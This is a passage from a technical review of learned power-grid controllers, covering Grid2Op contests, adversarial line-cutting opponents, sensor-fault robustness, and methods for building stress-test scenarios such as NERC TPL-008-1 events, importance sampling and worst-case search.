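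By default, a controller can change one line and one substation per step, and must then wait before changing the same equipment again. Under the 2020 rules, a line that stays overloaded for three steps disconnects and remains out for at least 50 minutes. The episode ends in failure if any load or generator is disconnected or the network splits. Before acting, a controller can test an action in a built-in simulation that uses forecasts of the next step. It cannot test every action, because the 36-substation grid has 66,918 possible busbar changes, almost 98 per cent of them at a single substation.

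The 2020 scoring scale runs from −100 for an immediate blackout to 100. A program that does nothing scores 0, and one that completes every scenario scores at least 80, with up to 20 more points for low operating costs.

### Contests without surprise outages

The first contest, in 2019, used a 14-bus grid with no line outages, so overloads came only from peaks in demand or generation. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2019) explain in *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* that an outage on such a small grid would usually have made the scenario impossible to complete. Doing nothing worked far better than acting at random, and a greedy program, which always takes the action with the best immediate effect, tended to get stuck in bad layouts.

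Learned controllers took the top places. They benefited from a 20-minute computing limit on each scenario, which forced programs that relied on simulation to cut their searches short.

The spring 2020 contest moved to the 36-substation grid and added planned maintenance. A team from the Korean institute KAIST won with a reinforcement-learning controller and a fixed rule that reconnected any disconnected line. Entrants knew the maintenance dates in advance, so this contest did not test the sudden loss of a line either.

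### An opponent that cuts lines

The robustness track of the second 2020 contest added such losses. Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, describe the program that caused them, called the opponent. Once a day, at a random time, it disconnects one line for four hours. It can choose from only ten lines, which the grid also takes out for maintenance, so controllers had met their absence before. The probability that it picks line $i$ is

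$$p_i = \frac{\rho_i/\alpha_i}{\sum_j \rho_j/\alpha_j}$$

where $\rho_i$ is the line's loading at that moment and $\alpha_i$ is its average loading. A line at 0.9 that averages 0.6 is therefore 1.5 times as likely to go as a line at 0.9 that always runs there. The opponent favours lines that are unusually busy, but it does not wait for a bad moment and does not learn.

Entrants could train their controllers against the opponent, a method called adversarial training. Omnes and colleagues ran several controllers on the spring test without the opponent and on the later test with it.

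| Controller | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of the robustness track | 71.2 | 61.1 |
| Second place | 64.0 | 52.4 |
| Third place | 73.7 | 45.0 |
| A leading entry from the spring contest | 58.2 | 19.1 |
| Program that only reconnects lines | 25.8 | 10.8 |

The spring entry lost far more than the winner did, as one would expect if training against the opponent helps. But different teams built these controllers with different methods, and only one of them came from the spring contest. Omnes and colleagues concede that this is too little for a firm conclusion. The later contest also let controllers change generator output, which the spring one did not. The two columns are also on different scales, because zero in each is the score of a program that does nothing, and that program presumably fails sooner when lines are going out.

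Their second test is more direct. At every step, it simulates the loss of each of the ten lines and checks whether anything overloads. The results go into a score:

$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j S_j, \qquad w_j = e^{-\lambda (j-1)/(n-1)}$$

Here $S_j$ is 1 if the grid withstands the outage and 0 if it does not, and the failures are listed first. Omnes and colleagues set $\lambda$ so that the worst fifth of the outages carry 95 per cent of the weight. With ten lines, a grid that withstands nine outages gets about 22 per cent of the maximum, and one that withstands eight gets 5 per cent. This weighting is close to the N-1 criterion.

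The winner's controller scored highest at almost all times, but the second- and third-place controllers did little better than the program that only reconnects lines. Those two may have earned their contest scores by reacting well after an outage, which this test does not measure. In scenarios with high loads, no controller kept the grid secure for long.

### An opponent that learns

In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021), Pan, Lee and colleagues built a stronger opponent by training it, like the controller, with reinforcement learning. Its reward is the controller's reward with the sign reversed, so it learns which lines do the most damage when cut. It can attack every 50 steps, or about every four hours, and can cut about a sixth of the lines. They excluded lines whose loss causes a blackout whatever the controller does.

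The controller that won both tracks of the 2020 contest, and had done best on the N-1 test, lasted all 864 steps (three days) without attacks. It lasted 155 steps when lines were cut at random, weighted by flow, and 7 steps (about half an hour) against the learned opponent. Pan and colleagues' attacks came much more often than the contest's, so some loss was inevitable, but the gap between 155 and 7 steps comes from which lines were cut.

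An attacker does not need access to the controller it attacks. The researchers trained an opponent against the KAIST controller, then used it against another team's controller, which lasted 98 steps instead of 451. The opponent had apparently learned which lines matter to the grid, as well as how the KAIST controller behaves.

They then retrained the KAIST controller, starting from a version that had already learned to run the grid without attacks. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 864, that the controller survived for each combination of training and testing opponent.

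| Trained against | No attack | Random cuts | Cuts weighted by flow | Learned opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opponent | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random cuts | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Cuts weighted by flow | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned opponent | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

This is better evidence than the contest scores because every row uses the same controller and grid. Training against random cuts helped a little against random cuts and not at all against the learned opponent. Training against the learned opponent helped against every kind of attack, and also when there was no attack.

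Under attack, the improved controller still failed after 26 to 35 hours on average. Its scores ranged from −16 to −39, below the 0 that a program gets for doing nothing on an undisturbed grid. Pan and colleagues kept the opponent fixed while the controller improved. A new opponent trained against the improved controller might find other weak lines.

### New generation mixes and later contests

The 2020 adaptability track varied the generation mix instead of the lines. *Learning to Run a Power Network Challenge* (2021), the organisers' account, reports that entrants received training data for five mixes with renewable shares spread between 10 and 30 per cent, and that the tests used unseen mixes within the same range. By that account the share did not rise during the contest, although van der Sar and colleagues describe the track as a rise from 10 to 30 per cent. The track therefore tested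 covariate shift without much extrapolation, and a controller that passed might still fail at a 40 per cent share.

The team that won the robustness track also won this track. Its controller uses a neural network to shortlist actions, then uses simulation to pick the one that leaves the lines least loaded. The second-place program used no learning. It simulated about 200 switching actions and chose among them.

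Controllers that made little or no use of learning also placed well in later contests. In 2021 the organisers asked controllers to raise an alarm when they needed human help. The runner-up simulated 208 actions whenever a line was in danger and took the best one, using a neural network only for the alarm. In 2022, when wind and solar supplied 40 per cent of the energy, the winner combined learning with a search through sequences of future actions, but the second and third places went to programs without learning. The second-placed team had also tried reinforcement learning but could not make it do better.

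### Learned against rule-based controllers

Contest rankings don't isolate the value of learning, because teams also differ in their rules, lists of actions and luck. Lehna and colleagues made a closer comparison, using the entry that came second in the 2020 robustness track. Its developers simulated all 66,918 busbar changes in many dangerous situations and kept the 208 that most often worked best. A rule-based controller chose among the 208 by simulation whenever a line's loading passed 0.9. A neural network learned to imitate this controller, and reinforcement learning refined the network.

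Lehna and colleagues improved the rules by adding 300 actions that keep the grid stable even if another line trips, and by returning substations to their normal layout when every line's loading was below 0.8. They then trained a new learned controller with the same additions. Each controller ran 24 one-week scenarios with 30 random seeds, which fix the simulator's chance events.

| Controller | Average score | Standard deviation across seeds |
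|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 38.4 | 4.2 |
| Rules with N-1 actions | 41.9 | 4.1 |
| Rules with N-1 actions and return to normal layout | 48.9 | 4.7 |
| Learned, with the same additions | 49.1 | 4.1 |

Two ordinary ideas from grid operation added more than ten points to the rule-based controller's score. Learning added another 0.2, which is not a statistically significant difference. The learned controller also uses fixed rules to reconnect lines and restore the normal layout.

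The best rule-based controller scored from 41.8 to 58.2 depending on the seed, so the seven points between second and third place in the 2020 contest could easily be luck. The comparison leaves out the original learned controller from that contest because it did poorly on all 30 seeds in a newer version of Grid2Op. Lehna and colleagues do not explain the poor results, but a controller that does badly after a simulator update is unlikely to cope well with a real grid.

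The clear advantage of learning was speed. An N-1 check of all 66,918 actions against ten possible outages would take about 670,000 power flows, or nearly two hours at 10 milliseconds each, but the controller has only five minutes. Shortening the list to 508 actions cuts this to under a minute. Most of the time saved therefore comes from the shorter list, but a network that ranks the actions can save more. *PowRL* (2022) reports that its learned controller ran faster and took fewer actions than earlier learned ones on the 2020 data.

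de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024), in *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, measured the speed. They worked on a 14-bus grid and trained a network only to imitate rule-based controllers, with no reinforcement learning. One of these controllers is greedy. The other also simulates the loss of further lines after each action. The table gives the share of days each controller completed, and its average computing time.

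| Controller | No outages | Two surprise outages a day | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 59.8% | 46.6% | – |
| Greedy rules | 99.7% | 81.8% | 0.68 s |
| N-1 rules | 100% | 92.4% | 4.7 s |
| Network alone | 96.3% | 86.3% | 0.0006 s |
| Network, with each action simulated first | 99.0% | 89.6% | 0.01 s |
| Same, with N-1 rules once a line overloads | 99.97% | 95.2% | 0.09 s |

The combination in the last row was about 50 times as fast as the N-1 rules and survived more outages. This is odd, because the network was trained to imitate those rules. De Jong and colleagues suggest that the network neglects rare actions, and that the common ones work in more situations.

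The network had not trained on surprise outages, but the opponent cut only six lines, and the network had trained on days with each of them out. The researchers excluded most low-voltage lines because the greedy controller failed on almost every day when those lines were out. A 95.2 per cent success rate still means a failed day about every three weeks, although no real grid of this size would lose a line twice a day. Real grids also change often, so de Jong and colleagues want controllers that work on grids they have not trained on.

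### False readings on an unchanged grid

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, falsify what the controller observes rather than disturb the grid itself. They start from the EU's AI Act, which requires AI in high-risk uses to be robust but gives no detailed method for measuring robustness. They tested the controller from Lehna and colleagues' work on a 14-bus grid in episodes of up to 28 days.

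One source of false readings imitates faulty equipment. At each step, with a set probability, it either replaces a reading with zero or multiplies it by a random factor, and the fault lasts half an hour on average. A calculated attack shifts every reading by up to 10 per cent, in whichever direction makes the controller's preferred action look worse. According to earlier work cited by Tjhay and colleagues, the usual checks on measurements cannot detect errors of that size. A learned attack uses reinforcement learning to choose which readings to falsify and when.

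Robustness has several measures here. If $R_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and $a_k$ the action, with $u$ for undisturbed and $p$ for disturbed, the two main ones are

$$\text{reward loss} = \sum_k R_k^u - \sum_k R_k^p, \qquad \text{changed actions} = \sum_k \mathbb{1}[a_k^p \neq a_k^u]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the actions differ and 0 when they match. Stability is high when few actions change. Other measures are how long the grid runs before it fails and the reward per action, which falls when a controller switches equipment needlessly.

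Resilience depends on how the reward falls and recovers. If the disturbance starts at step $t_0$, the reward is lowest at $t_{min}$, and it then climbs to its highest point at $t_{max}$,

$$\text{degradation time} = t_{min} - t_0, \qquad \text{recovery time} = t_{max} - t_{min}$$

In one example under the calculated attack, the reward fell for about 190 steps (16 hours) and recovered over about 110 steps (9 hours). Tjhay and colleagues also measure the area between the disturbed and undisturbed reward curves, which is close to the reward lost from the start of the disturbance.

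| False readings | Running time, compared with normal | Changed actions per 1,000 steps | Drops in reward per 1,000 steps | Average recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random faults, 20% chance per step | about 95% | 6.1 | 0.64 | 527 steps |
| Calculated attack | above 90% | 1.7 | 0.62 | 467 steps |
| Learned attack | below 30% | 53.4 | 0.38 | 518 steps |

The controller withstood random faults and the calculated attack fairly well. The learned attack brought the grid down early in most episodes, but it could also replace readings with zero or a very large number, which a simple data check might catch.

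The resilience figures are harder to trust. Judged by the number of drops, the controller looks most resilient under the attack that did the most damage. A blackout ends the episode, so a drop that leads to one has no recovery to measure. The area between the reward curves is also erratic. It was 47 per 1,000 steps when random faults had a 20 per cent chance, 146 at 40 per cent and 55 at 60 per cent, although more faults should do more harm. Recovery times are meaningful only alongside the share of episodes in which the grid survived.

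When a reading is false but the grid has not changed, the best action stays the same, so any change in the controller's action is suspect. After a line trips, a good controller should change its action, so a test that counts changes would penalise it.

Line outages and faulty sensors also need different defences. After a real outage with accurate readings, simulation is the most reliable help these controllers have, but it doesn't help when the readings are wrong. Suppose a controller acts when a line's loading passes 0.9. If the true loading is 0.97 and the sensor reads 10 per cent too low, the reading is 0.87 and the controller does nothing. A simulation would start from the same false reading. Withstanding the opponent in Grid2Op is therefore no evidence that a controller can withstand bad sensors, and a storm can bring down a line and its sensors together.

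### Voltage and frequency

Grid2Op automatically controls voltage and balances generation with demand, so the contests don't test either skill. Learned controllers for voltage and frequency face the same kind of shift but have less time to react.

A voltage controller raises or lowers reactive power to cancel a deviation from the target. If it responds to a deviation $v$ with a correction of size $k v$, and each unit of correction moves the voltage by $X$, the next deviation is

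$$v_{t+1} = (1 - kX)\,v_t$$

Suppose a controller trained in a simulator learns a gain $k$ that makes $kX = 0.8$. A 5 per cent voltage deviation then shrinks to 1 per cent and then to 0.2 per cent. If a line trips and the remaining route has three times the impedance, $X$ roughly triples and $kX$ becomes 2.4. The controller now turns a 5 per cent deviation into −7 per cent, then 9.8, then −13.7, so each correction makes the voltage worse. This is another case of concept drift. Designers can cap $k$ so that $kX$ stays below 2, provided they know how large $X$ can become.

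For frequency, the shift comes from the loss of heavy rotating machines. Just after a loss of generation $\Delta P$, the frequency falls at a rate of

$$\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2HS}$$

where $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $S$ the capacity of the machines running and $H$ their inertia constant in seconds. On a 50 Hz grid with 30 GW running and $H = 5$, losing 1 GW lowers the frequency by 0.17 Hz per second, so without any response it takes 3 seconds to fall by half a hertz. If solar plants replace many of the machines and $H$ averages 2 seconds over the same capacity, it takes 1.2 seconds. A battery controller that has learned to wait 2 seconds, so as not to react to noise, acts in time on the first grid and too late on the second.

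## How are test scenarios built?

A test score depends on the test cases as well as on the model. In the previous section, the same controller on the same grid failed far sooner against an opponent that had learned which lines to cut than against one that cut busy lines at random. A stress scenario is a test case that represents harsh or unusual operating conditions, and whoever builds it decides how hard the test is.

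### The procedure

Suppose an operator wants to know whether an OPF surrogate can set generators safely during an ice storm.

1. Name the hazard and the failure that would count. Here the hazard is freezing rain on a cold evening, and a failure is any set of generator settings that overloads a line in a full AC power flow. A tester who leaves this until later can usually find some measure on which the model did well.
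2. Choose a source of cases. The storm can come from the past record, an altered copy of it, a long weather simulation, a generative model or a search.
3. Derive weather, demand and outages from the same storm. Its temperature sets the heating load, its ice stops wind turbines and brings down lines, and neighbouring lines tend to fail together.
4. Simulate each case with a solver that does not depend on the model under test, and keep a list of the cases it cannot solve.
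5. Score the model, and run a simple alternative on the same cases for comparison. Include ordinary days too, because a score that covers only storms rewards a forecaster who predicts a storm every day.
6. Hold the cases back from training and from every later choice, such as which of two models to keep. Once a modeller has used a storm to pick a model, that storm is no longer a fair test of it.

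### Why a random split leaks the answers

Modellers often shuffle all the hours of a record, train on 80 per cent of them and test on the rest. With this split, 96 per cent of the test hours have at least one neighbouring hour in the training set. Suppose demand is 36.0 GW at 5 pm, 37.2 GW at 6 pm and 37.6 GW at 7 pm, and only the 6 pm value is in the test set. A program that ignores the weather and averages the two neighbouring hours predicts 36.8 GW, an error of 1.1 per cent. The program would be useless in service, because it needs the 7 pm reading to forecast demand at 6 pm.

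The shuffle also splits up storms. About 38 hours of a 48-hour storm go into training and 10 into the test, so the model trains on most of a storm that should be new to it in the test.

The remedy is to hold out whole blocks of time, such as an entire storm or winter, with a gap on either side. The gap should be at least as long as the model's longest time lag, which is a week for EDF's formula because it includes demand from a week earlier. Altered copies of a storm should be on the same side of the split as the original. Pretrained models also need a check for overlap between the test period and their pretraining data. Most of the AI weather models described earlier were trained on data from 1979 to 2017, so a cold spell from 1985 is not a new case for them, even if the power model that uses their forecasts has never trained on it.

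### Replaying past events

The simplest way to build a test scenario is to replay a past event. For example, a tester feeds the model the weather forecasts that were available before Winter Storm Elliott and compares its demand forecasts with the metered demand. Because the event happened, the conditions are physically possible, and the weather, demand and outages are consistent with one another.

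Replaying a past disturbance is most useful for finding failures that recur. A replay of the 2021 Odessa disturbance could have exposed the nine Texas solar sites that lost output in both 2021 and 2022, but not the five that lost output only in 2022.

Past events also happened on a different grid from today's. Since Winter Storm Uri in 2021, owners have added solar farms, batteries and data centres, so a tester replaying the storm has to combine its weather with today's equipment and estimate how that equipment would have behaved. There are also few severe storms to replay, and a model that fails in one storm out of five has about an even chance of passing three replays in a row.

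### Scaling and shifting the record

Testers can build more severe cases from real ones, for instance by raising demand by 15 per cent or lowering every temperature by 10 °C. This is quick, but changing one quantity alone breaks its links with the others. The table shows a hypothetical region on a 32 °C evening and two attempts to build a 40 °C evening from it.

| GW | Real evening, 32 °C | Demand raised by 15% | Built from 40 °C weather |
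|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 40 | 46 | 46 |
| Gas plants available | 38 | 38 | 36 |
| Wind | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Solar | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Surplus or shortfall | +5 | −1 | −7 |

Gas turbines produce less in hot air, and the still air that often accompanies a heatwave reduces wind power. The scaled case leaves out both effects and understates the shortfall by 6 GW. It also keeps the line limits of the milder evening, although lines can carry less current in hot, still air because they cool less well.

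Scaling historical data also preserves its daily and geographic patterns. Multiplying a normal Tuesday's demand by any factor therefore does not reproduce the French lockdown, when weekday demand resembled Saturday demand.

### Long weather records and climate projections

A reanalysis such as ERA5 supplies decades of reconstructed weather, including cold spells from before the demand record began. In the heating example, a −15 °C night from 1985 would require 54 GW with today's heat pumps and backup heaters, far more than meters would have recorded in 1985.

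As with synthetic training days, the 54 GW must come from a source other than the model under test. If the tester uses the same straight-line forecast to produce the "true" demand, the model scores perfectly and the tester learns nothing.

The consultancy Telos Energy (2024) told planners that it preferred modelled weather to station readings because only 200 to 300 sites have long, consistent records. Station instruments also change over time, hourly values are lacking, and averaging a few stations represents a wide area poorly. The consultancy recommended a 43-year dataset from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Modelled weather is also imperfect, because a coarse spatial grid smooths out wind peaks.

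Climate projections extend test scenarios to weather that has not happened yet. They suit slow changes such as hotter summers, but climate models give different local extremes, and the projections cannot be checked against observed outcomes.

### The North American heat and cold cases

NERC's planning standard TPL-008-1, *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Temperature Events*, requires planners to study one extreme heat event and one extreme cold event, drawn from long weather records, for each zone at least once every five years. FERC (2025) approved the standard and counted 62 planning coordinators and 204 transmission planners that must comply.

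Planners must choose each event from at least 40 years of temperature data, and it must rank among the 20 most extreme by three-day average. For cold, they average the daily minimum over the zone and over three days. Nights of −14, −17 and −12 °C average −14.3 °C, so they rank above a night at −20 °C between two at −8 °C, which average −12 °C, although the coldest hour of the second spell puts more strain on the grid. The rule also allows fairly common events, since 20 events in 40 years is one every two years, so a planner may choose a severe spell well short of the record.

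To build its example events, NERC's *Extreme Heat and Cold Weather Benchmark Events Example* ranked the 40 hottest and 40 coldest three-day periods in each of 11 zones. It gave priority to events that affected several zones at once, when neighbours have the least power to spare.

The planners then build a full network model for the event and adjust demand, generation, transmission and imports to the temperature. Kang's 2025 ERCOT presentation, *Reliability Standard TPL-008-1*, includes simultaneous plant and line outages and reduced equipment ratings among the adjustments. Planners also build a second, "sensitivity" case that changes at least one assumption, such as demand. In each case they simulate losing one element or two adjacent circuits on the same towers, mostly at 200 kilovolts and above. They study the losses they expect to be most severe and must record why they chose them. If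 the main case violates a limit with all elements in service or with one out, they must produce a plan to fix it.

These cases would best suit tests of OPF and power-flow surrogates, because each is a complete network under harsh but consistent conditions and a conventional solver can provide the answer for comparison. But each zone has only four cases, two main and two sensitivity, so testers would need to vary the loads and outages around them. Testers could use the simulated disturbances to check stability detectors, but the equipment models might repeat the mistakes made with the Odessa solar plants.

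The cases are less useful for testing demand forecasts, because their demand is the planners' assumption for a year at least six years ahead. The event dates are more useful, since a forecaster can leave those days out of training and then test on them. NERC's *TPL-008-1 Benchmark Temperature Events* (2025) has hourly data for Florida and New England but not for central Canada or the Maritimes. According to NERC, the library's daily files list temperatures and three-day averages, so data on wind, cloud and ice must come from other sources. Each case is a snapshot of one moment, which is not enough to test a controller that acts every five minutes.

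Few cases exist yet. Under Kang's timetable, the rules on choosing events and building cases take effect in April 2028, and those on simulating outages in April 2030. ERCOT plans to finish its first study by December 2029. Planners must share results on request with organisations with a reliability-related need, which would exclude most academic researchers. FERC expects NERC to add future weather projections to its library, which so far is based on 43 years of past weather.

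### Why nobody can list every outage

Weather is only half of a scenario, because the tester also has to decide which equipment fails. The standard 118-bus test network has 186 branches (lines and transformers). The number of ways to lose *k* of them is

$$\binom{186}{k} = \frac{186!}{k!\,(186-k)!}$$

The table assumes 10 milliseconds per power flow.

| Branches lost | Combinations | Time for one hour of load | Time for a year of hours |
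|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 186 | 2 seconds | 4.5 hours |
| 2 | 17,205 | 3 minutes | 17 days |
| 3 | 1,055,240 | 3 hours | 3 years |
| 4 | 48,277,230 | 6 days | 134 years |

A computer can check every single outage on this network, but every pair of outages only for a limited number of hours. An ice storm may take out ten lines, and real networks have thousands, so there are too many combinations to check. Faster computers can only extend these checks to combinations with one or two more outages.

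Screening spends the computing time on the outages most likely to matter. A fast approximation ranks all the combinations, and the full AC calculation runs only on the worst. When line *k* trips, the DC approximation gives the new flow on line *l* as

$$f_l^{\,new} = f_l + D_{lk}\,f_k$$

where $D_{lk}$ is the share of line *k*'s flow that moves to line *l*. Engineers calculate these shares once for each network. In the triangle network of the OPF section, the line between buses 1 and 2 carries 50 MW and all of it moves to the direct line, which goes from 100 to 150 MW.

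Running AC calculations on only the worst-ranked 5 per cent of the 17,205 pairs takes 9 seconds instead of 3 minutes. However, the DC approximation used for the ranking leaves out voltage, so it could rank an outage as harmless when it would actually cause a voltage collapse.

### Importance sampling

Testers who cannot run every case can draw a random sample, but a sample that follows ordinary operation contains few harsh cases. Importance sampling draws harsh cases more often than they occur and then gives each one less weight. If *P(x)* is the probability of case *x* in real operation and *Q(x)* its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate over *n* cases is

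$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\text{model fails on } x_i]\;\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

Suppose 2 per cent of hours are harsh, and a surrogate fails in 5 per cent of those and never in the rest. Its true failure rate is 1 in 1,000. An ordinary sample of 1,000 hours contains about 20 harsh hours and one failure on average, with a 37 per cent chance of no failures. If the tester instead draws 500 harsh hours and 500 ordinary ones, about 25 failures appear. Harsh hours make up 2 per cent of all hours but 50 per cent of this sample, so each gets a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. The estimated failure rate is then 25 × 0.04 / 1,000, which matches the true rate. The typical error falls from about 100 per cent of the true rate to 20 per cent. An ordinary sample would need about 25,000 hours for the same precision.

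Calculating the weights requires knowing how common harsh hours are. If harsh hours make up 4 per cent of the coming decade instead of the assumed 2, the true failure rate is twice the estimate. For record-breaking weather, nobody knows *P(x)* with much confidence.

Oversampling can also go too far. If only 10 of the 1,000 cases were ordinary, each would have a weight of 98, and a single ordinary failure would swamp the result. A common protection is to mix the two sources:

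$$Q(x) = (1-\alpha)\,P(x) + \alpha\,R(x)$$

Here *P* supplies historically likely cases, *R* supplies rare ones, and $\alpha$ is the share drawn from *R*. No weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$, which is 2 when half the cases come from each. The PFΔ power-flow dataset also combines ordinary cases with some pushed close to voltage collapse. The competition opponent chose unusually busy lines more often.

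A weighted average is the right measure of expected cost, but testers should also report the harsh cases separately. A surrogate that fails in 5 per cent of harsh hours may be unacceptable even if its overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000.

### Generating dangerous outages

A generative model learns the patterns in a set of examples and produces new examples like them. *A Diffusion-based Generative Machine Learning Paradigm for Dynamic Contingency Screening* (Tran, Muknahallipatna and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model to propose the power line whose loss would bring the grid closest to voltage collapse.

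They measure that closeness by raising the loads step by step from a base pattern towards a much heavier target:

$$P(\lambda) = P_{base} + \lambda\,(P_{target} - P_{base})$$

The margin is the largest $\lambda$ with a stable solution. For a 100 MW load with a 500 MW target, a margin of 0.2 means the grid can supply up to 180 MW there. If losing a line cuts the margin to 0.05, the limit falls to 120 MW.

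To make training data, Tran and colleagues scaled the loads at random to between 50 and 150 per cent of normal, removed one random line and calculated the margin. They kept the tenth of the cases with the smallest margins. Each case becomes a kind of image, with one table for the loads and another that marks which buses have a line between them. In training, the method blurs each image with random noise:

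$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\epsilon$$

where $x_0$ is the original, $\epsilon$ is noise and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ shrinks towards zero as *t* grows. A neural network learns to undo the blurring, with the grid's present state as a guide. In use, it starts from pure noise and works back to a new image, which contains the proposed outage.

The test ranked each proposed outage by danger among all possible single outages for the same loads. On a 14-bus network with 18 possible outages, every proposal fell in the more dangerous half. So did 99 per cent of proposals on a 30-bus network with 38 possible outages, and 83 per cent on a 118-bus network with 186. On the 118-bus network, most proposals ranked between 5th and 20th.

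On the 118-bus network, 83 per cent of the model's proposals came from the worse half of outages, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. But this measure counts the worst outage and the twelfth worst equally, and an operator has more need to find the worst. The method also saves little time here. If each margin takes 30 power flows of 10 milliseconds, checking all 186 outages takes under a minute. It would save much more time on pairs and triples of outages, but Tran and colleagues tested only single-line outages.

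The training data also leave out cases in which the margin calculation finds no solution, and some of those may be outages that the grid could not survive. The method keeps only the cases with the smallest margins across all load patterns together, which probably favours heavy loads and leaves few examples of dangerous outages when load is light. Because the tables have a row and a column for every bus, their size grows with the square of the number of buses, and the 9,241-bus network would need 85 million entries per table.

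### Searching for the worst case

A search looks for the conditions in which one particular model does worst. If *v(x)* measures how badly the model's answer breaks a limit in case *x*, the search solves

$$\max_{x \in X} \; v(x)$$

where *X* is the set of cases the tester allows.

In the triangle, suppose *d* MW of the city's 240 MW load moves to bus 2, perhaps because a company shifts computing work between data centres. At first the direct line to the city is the bottleneck, and the cheapest output for bus 1 within the line limits is 150 + *d*/2. A surrogate trained on moves of up to 100 MW learns this rule exactly and passes every test in that range. Under the rule, the line from bus 1 to bus 2 carries 50 + *d*/2, so it reaches its 100 MW limit at *d* = 100. At *d* = 160 the surrogate sets bus 1 to 230 MW, and the line to bus 2 carries 130 MW, which is 30 MW over its limit.

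A search that records only overloads gets zero for every *d* up to 100, so its results don't indicate that a larger *d* would cause a failure. A search that tracks the loading of each line finds that the second line gains half a megawatt for each megawatt moved, and follows that trend to the failure. Searches can get stuck this way on larger grids too, so finding no failure doesn't prove that none exists.

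The set *X* matters as much as the search method. If it allows 300 MW of demand to shift when customers can shift only 80 MW, the search returns a failure that can't occur. If it keeps every line in service, the search doesn't cover outages. The result also applies only to the model version tested, because retraining can remove that weakness and create another.

### PowerZooJax as a worked catalogue

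*PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a set of simulated control tasks with ready-made stress tests. (This is not the Pan whose team trained the learned opponent.) Each stress test is a set of cases that changes one condition. The simulator runs entirely on a graphics processor. Training controllers for one task took 79 seconds, compared with about 17 hours when an ordinary processor ran the simulation.

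| Task | Test split | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 54 generators on 118 buses | Load stress | Demand up 15% |
| | Line tightening | Line limits cut to 85% |
| Run 12 batteries, solar inverters and flexible loads on 141 buses | Solar shift | Solar capacity doubled |
| | Voltage tightening | Allowed band narrows from 0.94–1.06 to 0.96–1.04 of normal |
| | Load stress | Higher demand |
| Bid five generators into a market | Demand shift | Demand up 10% |
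| | Renewable shock | Wind output down 5% |
| Run a data centre with solar, a battery and a diesel generator | Renewable drought | Less renewable power |
| | Cooling stress | Greater cooling need |

The 118-bus task gives the clearest results. The table shows the daily cost on ordinary days and the share of half-hours with at least one overloaded line.

| Scheduling method | Cost, £ million a day | Ordinary days | Lines at 85% | Demand up 15% |
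|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, rewarded for low cost only | 1.58 | 35.5% | 49.3% | 41.2% |
| Cheapest generators first | 2.89 | 12.4% | 33.7% | 16.8% |
| Learned, with penalties for broken limits | 3.50 | 5.9% | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| Every generator on | 4.34 | 3.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The first controller overloaded lines more than a third of the time on ordinary days, so it did not need a stress test. The test is more informative about the controller with penalties. On ordinary days, that controller overloads lines somewhat more often than running every generator does, but costs £0.84 million a day less. With tighter line limits, it overloads lines three times as often.

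On ordinary days in the 141-bus task, all five methods, including doing nothing, kept the voltage in its band almost all the time, so an ordinary test would miss the differences between them. With a narrower band, doing nothing broke the limit in 8.7 of the 48 half-hours, a simple local rule in 6.0 and the best learned controllers in 4.9. A version trained with a single adjustable penalty weight for all types of violation broke it in 7.9. Only the band had changed, so the controllers made the same decisions as before. The test therefore measures how much margin they had left within the original band, not how they react to a tighter limit.

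Large amounts of rooftop solar can push voltages too high at midday, but on this feeder the highest voltage never exceeded the level at the substation, even with solar capacity doubled. A good score on the solar-shift split is therefore no evidence that a controller can handle excess voltage. Before using a split, a tester should check that at least one simple method fails on it in the expected way.

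In the market task, the "stress" raised the profit of every bidding strategy, because scarce power sells at higher prices. A 5 per cent drop in wind is also far milder than a calm week. For the data centre, Pan and colleagues report results for ordinary days, when no method ran short of power or overheated the servers. They have not yet used the renewable drought split to show whether any method could also manage without solar power.

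In the 118-bus task, even the baseline test on ordinary days includes some covariate shift. The controllers trained on data from April to December 2025 and were tested on data from January to March 2026. Splitting by date avoids dividing neighbouring hours between the training and test sets, but it leaves late winter out of the training data.

The catalogue leaves out two conditions described as damaging in earlier sections. No split removes a transmission line, and the 118-bus controller receives a perfect forecast of total demand for the next two hours. In a real storm, demand, outages and forecast errors grow together. Pan and colleagues describe the networks as public or synthetic and say that good scores are not "a guarantee of safe real-world power system operation".

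### Telling a harsh case from an impossible one

A model that fails on an impossible case has not shown a weakness that matters, and time spent fixing it is wasted. Testers can catch many such cases by looking at how quantities occur together. Suppose two towns 30 km apart each have winter temperatures that average 0 °C with a standard deviation of 5 °C, and the two temperatures have a correlation of 0.95. The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a combination *x* is:

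$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ holds the averages and $\Sigma$ describes how much the quantities vary and how closely they move together. With both towns at −15 °C, the distance is 3.0. With one at −10 °C and the other at 0 °C, it is 6.4, so the second case is far less plausible although neither town is as cold. Independent random draws for each bus produce many cases of the second kind and very few cold evenings that affect the whole region.

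If a scenario is far from the historical data, the tester should look for a physical cause and delete the scenario only if there is none. Weekday demand during the French lockdown, for example, would have looked implausible in 2019. The tester can check whether something similar has happened on another grid, whether the temperature could fall that fast, and whether customers have enough equipment to draw that much power.

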